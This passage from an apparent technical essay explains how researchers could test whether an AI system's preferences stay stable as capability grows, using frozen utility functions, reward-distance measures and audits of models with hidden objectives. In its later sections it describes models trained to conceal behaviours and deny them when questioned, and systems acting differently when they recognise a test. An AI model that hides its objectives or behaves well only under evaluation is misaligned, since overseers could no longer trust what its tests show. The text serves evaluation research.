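Researchers can't simply reuse one model's probe on another, because each network arranges its activations differently. To compare model sizes, they have to train a new probe for each model and compare the predicted utilities. If they have two copies of one network saved at nearby points in training, they could try the earlier copy's probe on the later one. If it still predicts the later copy's choices, both the preferences and their representation have probably stayed much the same. If it fails, they should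 train a new probe before concluding that the preferences changed, since training may only have moved the same utilities to a different direction in the activations.

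## Testing whether one function holds from one capability level to the next

Researchers fit a utility function to a weaker system, freeze it, and check how well it predicts a stronger system's choices. Trying a probe from an earlier copy of a network on a later copy is a small case of this test. Measures of coherence can't replace the test, because a stronger system can be more coherent than a weaker one and still rank outcomes differently.

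### The frozen-function test

The test goes as follows:

1. *Set the rules.* Before they see any data from the stronger system, researchers list the outcomes, state which changes in the planner they will allow, and decide what result would count as a failure.
2. *Fit at the lower levels.* They fit a function to the weaker system's choices, at more than one level if possible, and check it on held-out choices.
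3. *Freeze the function.* From here on, the order of the outcomes and the relative distances between their utilities stay fixed. Researchers may adjust only what they named at the start, such as one number for how decisively the stronger system chooses. They estimate that number from harmless questions that they don't use again.
4. *Predict.* They use the frozen function to predict the stronger system's choices, including choices that take effect and options that the weaker system could not have carried out.
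5. *Refit.* They fit a new function to other choices by the stronger system. Its accuracy on the test choices shows roughly how well any fitted function could do.
6. *Compare.* They set the frozen function's predictions beside those of the refitted function and of simple baselines.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) shows why the test needs options that the system would not normally take. Suppose a user ranks three states A, B, C, from best to worst, and an agent has learned the ranking A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user ranks last. Greater capability usually adds options instead of removing them, but the problem is the same, because watching the agent go to A doesn't show how it ranks the other states.

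The baselines matter because language models resemble one another. Wang and colleagues found in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the models they tested had similar preferences among types of question. A function fitted to an unrelated model might therefore predict the stronger system's choices fairly well. If the frozen function predicts them no better than that function does, it has captured what language models generally prefer, and its success is weak evidence that this system kept its own values.

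A suitable score is the *log loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the option the system chose. Lower is better. With invented numbers, a test might come out like this:

| Predictor | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Function from an unrelated model | 0.45 |
| Frozen function | 0.40 |
| Refitted function | 0.30 |

The frozen function achieves 74% of the refitted function's improvement over a coin flip (0.29 out of 0.39), but only 33% of its improvement over the unrelated model (0.05 out of 0.15). The 33% figure is the better guide to how much of this system's own preferences carried over.

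### Separating decisiveness from values

Suppose a weak model picks A over B 73% of the time and A over C 62% of the time. A stronger model picks A over B 95% of the time. If the two models have the same values, how often should the stronger one pick A over C?

Under logistic choice, the rule behind the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the gap in utility multiplied by a number k for decisiveness:

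ln[P(x over y) / P(y over x)] = k·(u(x) − u(y)).

With k set to 1 for the weak model, the gap between A and B is ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99 and the gap between A and C is ln(62/38) ≈ 0.49, so C lies about halfway down from A to B. For the stronger model, the log-odds of A over B are ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94, which is 2.96 times the weak model's. If only decisiveness changed, the log-odds of A over C should grow by the same factor, to 2.96 × 0.49 ≈ 1.45, and the stronger model should pick A over C about 81% of the time.

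Now suppose it picks A over C only 55% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.20. That is less than half the weak model's log-odds for the same pair, although the log-odds for A over B have tripled. No single k can produce both changes, so either the model's values have changed or logistic choice doesn't correctly describe how it chooses.

Asking the AI to choose between B and C helps to tell these apart. Log-odds add under a logistic choice model, so the log-odds of choosing C over B should be 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.74, or about a 94% chance of picking C. If the AI picks C that often, C has moved from halfway down the scale to nearly level with A. If it picks C only 70% of the time, no set of utilities fits all three results under that model. This could happen if the AI's answers about C are especially noisy, since noise moves both comparisons with C towards 50%. Researchers should then try a Thurstonian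 model, which lets C have its own variance.

Random guessing is a less likely explanation, because allowing for it still leaves the prediction for A over C far from 55%. If the weak model had ignored the question and guessed 30% of the time, the prediction would fall from 81% to 79%. If the stronger model had guessed 8% of the time, the prediction would rise to 87%.

A test that counted only correct predictions would miss the change, because the frozen function predicts that the stronger model will usually pick A over C, and the model still does so 55% of the time. Log loss does detect the change. A prediction of 81% has an average log loss of 0.49 if the true rate is 81%, but 0.86 if the true rate is 55%, which is worse than predicting 50%.

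The calculation also needs far more data than elicitation studies usually collect for one pair. With 20 answers, the weak model's gap of 0.49 has a standard error of about 0.46. Within one standard error of that gap, the prediction for the stronger model ranges from 52% to 94%, even if the other two percentages are exact. With 1,000 answers for each pair, the corresponding range is about 77% to 84%, including the error in all three percentages. Researchers can collect fewer answers by estimating one k from many pairs at once, but they still need many answers about each dangerous outcome.

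Buchanan and Foster report estimates from which one can see both patterns. They describe each model's choices between investments with the utility

V = expected return − β·risk,

and estimate a separate number κ for how strongly a difference in V moves the model's scores. So κ measures decisiveness and β measures a value, namely aversion to risk. Two of their model families come in two sizes:

| Model | Decisiveness κ | Risk aversion β |
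|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 |

The larger Qwen model is twice as decisive as the smaller one and has the same risk aversion to three decimal places, so a function frozen at 8B should predict the larger model's choices well after rescaling. The larger Llama model is four times as decisive as the smaller one but only a little over half as risk-averse. Suppose one investment returns 5 points more than another but has 700 more units of risk. With the small Llama's risk aversion (β) and the large one's decisiveness (κ), the frozen function gives the riskier investment log-odds of 0.162 × (5 − 6.3) ≈ −0.21, or a 45% chance of being chosen. With the large model's own β, the chance is 56%, so the frozen function wrongly predicts that the large model will favour the safer investment.

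Two pairs of models can't show which pattern is typical. The Llama models also differ in size by a factor of almost nine, while the Qwen models differ by a factor of less than two. The 70B Llama assigned about a quarter of its probability to words other than the option labels, so its estimates may be less reliable.

### Letting the planner change

In long tasks, more than decisiveness can change. A stronger system may also look further ahead or repeat itself less. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* offers a way to allow for this. Its model of an agent has one set of numbers for preferences and another for how the agent turns them into choices. The preferences are weights on outcomes such as the agent's own payoff and its partner's. The other numbers are

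- how closely choices follow the calculated values,
- how heavily the agent discounts later rounds,
- how often it looks only one round ahead,
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and
- how often it acts at random.

The researchers estimate both sets together because either can explain the same behavior. An agent that contributes little to a shared fund may care little about its partner, or it may overlook rewards that arrive in later rounds. Varying the number of rounds from one to five helps distinguish the two explanations.

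The study is close to a frozen-function test, but it varies the game instead of the capability level. The researchers fitted the model to choices in one game and used it to predict choices in two others. The games involved paying into a public fund, contributing to avert a shared loss, and harvesting a resource that can collapse. Models fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others, although the inferred weights varied between games. The three language models have between 27 and 31 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about scale. To adapt the method, researchers would freeze the weights on outcomes at the lower capability level and re-estimate only the other numbers at the higher one.

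### Measuring the distance between two functions

Prediction scores show how much less accurately the frozen function predicts choices than the refitted one. To find where the two functions disagree, researchers have to compare them directly and ignore differences that don't affect choices.

To compare two utility functions over a list of outcomes, researchers only need to remove differences in scale and zero point. They can subtract each function's average and divide by its spread, or calculate the correlation between the two lists of utilities, which does both. Either way, the result hides detail. In the example above, the weak model's utilities for A, C and B are 0, −0.49 and −0.99, and the stronger model's are 0, −0.20 and −2.94. The correlation is still 0.90, though C has moved from about halfway between A and B to very near A.

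For reward functions, researchers also have to remove potential shaping, which adds reward for entering a state and subtracts it again on leaving. Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) distance to do this. EPIC replaces the reward for going from state s to state s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action taken, and S, A and S′ are a random state, action and next state. The added terms depend on the average reward for leaving s′, for leaving s, and overall. Shaping changes those averages by just enough to cancel its effect on the original reward.

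Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, X and Y, with no discounting. The shaped reward below adds 4 for entering Y from X and subtracts 4 for going back:

| Move | Original | Shaped | Either one after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| X to Y | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Y to X | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay in Y | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.33 before the adjustment and are identical after it. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of moves, and the distance between the rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

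EPIC distances also obey the triangle inequality. If the functions at the first and second capability levels are at most 0.05 apart, and those at the second and third are too, then the first and third are at most 0.10 apart. Ten such changes could add up to 0.50, so researchers should compare each new system's function with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor's.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose, judged by one reward, if it follows the best policy for the other. The limit holds even in environments where nobody has tested the agent, but it can be very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a typical reward of 1 per step, a distance of 0.01 guarantees at best a loss below 16, out of a total of around 100 at stake. The guarantee also weakens if the sample of moves leaves out places the best policies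 lead to.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another problem with EPIC. EPIC averages rewards over random pairs of states, including pairs that no single move connects. A reward function inferred from real behaviour can give meaningless values for these impossible moves.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced the kind of distance that Patel and colleagues used to check inferred rewards. Unlike EPIC, it takes the environment into account. A STARC distance has three stages. It first removes shaping, for example by replacing the reward for each action with

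E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value of continuing with some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The result is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. More generally, the distance bounds the worst possible loss from above and below, as a share of the range of reward available. A small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some change of policy that looks good under one reward is costly under the other. EPIC guarantees neither of these in that form.

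Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states. Distances measured by a version of STARC built like EPIC had a correlation of 0.856 with actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC itself.

STARC needs some care when used to compare reward functions across capability levels, because it averages over the possible results of an action. Suppose an action leads to one of two results with equal probability. One reward function gives 5 to each result, and the other gives 0 to the first and 10 to the second. Both average 5, so STARC treats them as the same in this environment. But if a stronger system can produce the second result 90% of the time, the action is worth 5 under one function and 9 under the other. Researchers should therefore calculate the distance using the stronger system's probabilities for each result. Skalse and colleagues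 give the same advice for any reward function that people will use in a new environment.

Estimates in large environments can also be far too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the method ranked the two correctly despite getting the sizes wrong. A reported distance of 0.9 could therefore mean that the system's values have not changed. Researchers can calibrate the figure by also measuring the distance between two functions known to be equivalent, and between two functions fitted to separate halves of one system's choices.

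### Which outcomes deserve weight

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function, called Mirage, to make distances like their EPIC misleadingly small. In the task, a simulated agent has to find its way around a wall to a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017 when the researchers sampled moves from an agent that wandered at random, and 0.00005 when they sampled from an expert, which goes straight to the goal. Yet an agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, far below the −5.2 scored by an agent trained on the true reward.

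A mixture of random and expert moves revealed the problem and gave a distance of 0.397. The expert moves got the agent past the wall, and the random moves then took it away from the goal and towards the false one. A frozen-function test therefore needs a wider range of outcomes than a system's ordinary behaviour or a random sample provides. Researchers could combine outcomes from ordinary use, outcomes the stronger system reaches when told to pursue a harmful goal in a sandbox, and outcomes experts think it could bring about.

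But even when the list of outcomes has good coverage, an average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose 500 outcomes have utilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and from one capability level to the next only the utility of tampering changes, from −3 to +3. The correlation between the two functions is still about 0.96. Noise alone could easily produce a lower correlation between two fits to the same system's answers.

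Outcomes that only the stronger system could bring about deserve the most weight, especially if nobody could undo them. The top of the ranking also matters more than the middle. A capable system seeks out what it ranks highest, so an error there can determine everything it does, as it did with Mirage, while swapping two mediocre outcomes may not change its behaviour.

Reporting dangerous outcomes one by one is better than giving them extra weight in an average. For each one, researchers can estimate how far its utility is below that of the harmless alternatives the system would have at the time, and how uncertain that gap is. If any dangerous outcome rises above those alternatives, the test has failed, whatever the overall correlation. But if each of 40 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, so researchers should ask more questions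 about a flagged outcome before concluding that the system's values have changed.

### Models with a known objective

If a frozen function fails to predict an ordinary language model, researchers can't easily tell whether the model's values changed or their method doesn't work. They could find out by running the whole test on models whose objective they know. They would take one model family in several sizes and train four sets of models:

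- models with the same utility function at every size, which should pass;
- models with the same function except that one dangerous outcome moves to the top at the largest size, which should fail at that outcome;
- models that rank a dangerous outcome at the top at every size, which should prove stable but unacceptable; and
- models that answer questions according to one function and act according to another, which should fail once their choices take effect.

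The people who run the test should not know which set they have.

Buchanan and Foster have done part of this at one model size. They trained Llama 3.1 8B so that its log-odds between investments matched those of a chosen utility function, then estimated its risk aversion from new choices. They recovered a β of 0.000087 when the target was 0.0001, and 0.00456 when it was 0.0045. They say that both targets lie within their 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from the estimate. The estimates are still close, and the small errors may come from training that slightly missed its target.

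Such models may be too easy a test, however, because the utility function explained over 99% of the variation in their scores, compared with 89% for the original model. A control should therefore include models that follow their function only roughly, as ordinary models do.

Auditing research offers many more models with known objectives, called *model organisms*. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing how the model behaves, an idea taken from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers then used two methods to train all the models not to admit their behaviour.

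An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only use ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write varied openings for the questioned model to continue. The tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but helped much less with models trained on conversations. A control that used only one kind of training could therefore make a method look far better or worse than it is.

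*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) scores auditors on prediction, as the frozen-function test does. The researchers trained 720 models to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. The auditor, an AI agent, saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as looking inside it. When they were missing or false, tools that trace which inputs drive the output improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while several other tools for looking inside the model gave no reliable benefit. This supports including models whose answers misrepresent their choices, since a method that relies on answers could otherwise pass only because the answers were truthful.

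Training an objective into a model can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando*. The models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining them with DPO reversed much of the damage. One common tool for reading a model's internal states also recovered the hidden rule better from the models whose abilities had improved most.

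This matters for a comparison of sizes. If training damages small models more than large ones, the small models' choices will be more erratic, and the test may report a difference in values that is only a difference in damage. Researchers should therefore check knowledge, conversation and reasoning at every size. Wang, Bau and Wallace also suggest a repair, which is to average the trained model's weights with those of the original:

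new weights = (1 − q)·original + q·trained,

where q runs from 0 to 1. A lower q preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the trained objective.

Researchers can test the method on models with known objectives, but success there doesn't show that it works on other systems. A goal that researchers add through brief training may be easier to find than one that a model acquires over its whole development.

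### How the test can fail

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Good fit without prediction | The function predicts answers to new questions, but predicts choices that take effect no better than the baselines do. |
| Drift | The refitted function clearly beats the frozen one, and the adjustments researchers allowed in advance can't close the gap. |
| Wrong choice model | No set of utilities fits the choices at one level, for example because the log-odds do not add up. |
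| Stable but unacceptable content | The frozen function predicts well at every level and ranks a dangerous outcome above the harmless alternatives. |
| Answers shaped by awareness of being tested | Choices change with clues that the situation is a test, and the function predicts behaviour in tests better than in ordinary use. |

In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments on effort, the utilities they fitted to MiMo-V2.5-Pro for one set of outcomes correctly predicted every held-out choice. But what was at stake affected this model's writing no more reliably than it affected the other models' writing.

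Drift need not be dangerous, and it may follow a pattern, as the growing aversion to tedious work did. With three or more capability levels, researchers can also test whether a function that extends the trend from the lower levels predicts values at the highest. If it does, they could still predict the next system's values, but they would be assuming that the trend continues, not that values stay constant.

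People have to read the ranking to detect unacceptable content in it, preferably before they see its prediction score, so that a good score doesn't make them more lenient.

Failures caused by systems recognising that they are being tested are the hardest to detect, because the frozen and refitted functions can still agree. If both systems give respectable answers whenever they recognise a test, the function will seem stable even though it may describe only their behaviour in tests. The risk probably grows with capability, since a more capable system should be better at recognising tests.

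Evidence from 2026 makes this a practical concern, though it doesn't show how common the problem is. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait-trained model improved less on evaluations drawn from real use, perhaps partly because it could recognise tests, though harder tasks or other differences between the evaluations could also explain the gap. Trainers taught the *AuditBench* models to behave in one way and deny it when questioned, so these models show that training can produce this behaviour, but they are not evidence that models develop it by themselves.

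To check whether a system chooses differently when it recognises a test, researchers can present the same choice in an obvious test, in a realistic simulation and, where it is safe, in real use. Suppose the stronger system picks a harmless option over a forbidden shortcut 99% of the time in the obvious test and 90% of the time in the realistic simulation. The log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.2, so a function fitted to the obvious test would overstate the gap in utility between the two options by a factor of about two. Matching choices would be only weak reassurance, because the system may have recognised both as tests. Researchers also can never offer the most dangerous options in real use.

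### Estimating behaviour from the weights

All of these tests sample a system's behavior. If a system causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, a thousand trials will almost certainly contain none. A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, and they show even less if the system behaves differently in trials than in real use.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, is trying to avoid this limit by calculating how often a model would fail from its weights, the numbers that training sets. One of its researchers describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, as a personal view. It would work like this:

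1. Monitor training and record each structure in the network as it forms.
2. Use those records to improve a *mechanistic estimator*, a procedure that works out a model's average behaviour from its weights.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the situations the model will meet, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model further until that estimate is acceptably low.

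ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its guiding rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. In the post's example, each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with a score of +1 and 480 with −1, the total is 40. An ordinary sample estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers follow the same pattern. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another, so the checked scores give no information about the rest. The estimate is therefore 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

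For an AI model, the corresponding mistake would be to conclude from a thousand harmless answers that the rest are harmless. Training has selected the model's weights for behaviour that looks good to people, and possibly for behaviour that fools them. The estimator would therefore have to derive the model's behaviour from how its parts work, without relying on sampled outputs from the whole model or any component.

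ARC's working conjecture, the *Matching Sampling Principle*, is that for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC's main success so far is with multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as the mean and variance, layer by layer up to the output. When the inputs are normally distributed, it estimates the network's average output with less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy.

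This is still a long way from a language model. A trained network is not random, so the estimator must account for the structures that training created. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind. It also thinks that monitoring has to happen during training, because cryptography suggests that a finished network's workings could be impossible to uncover with any practical analysis. Real inputs are also difficult to handle, because nobody can calculate from first principles what people will ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn that from samples, on the grounds that the world, unlike the model, has not been selected to deceive anyone.

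The plan would apply equally to a system with incoherent preferences, or to one that just refuses certain actions, because it doesn't use the AI's own utility function. But it still needs a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, or states of the world, to define catastrophe for the estimator. The post calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. A list of dangerous outcomes from a frozen-function test might help people write such a definition, although turning a sentence about tampering into a precise function is itself hard.

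Even a working estimator would not prove its results. It would rely on presumptions, like the one about prime factors, that can turn out to be false. ARC hopes that whenever one fails, somebody can find the reason and add it to the estimator. Training a model to lower the estimate would also reward any weights that exploit a flaw in the estimator, so it would have to stay accurate under that training. The result would apply only to the model whose weights were used to calculate it. A frozen utility function can predict the next system's choices before anyone has built that system, whereas ARC's method would have to follow the system's training from the start.
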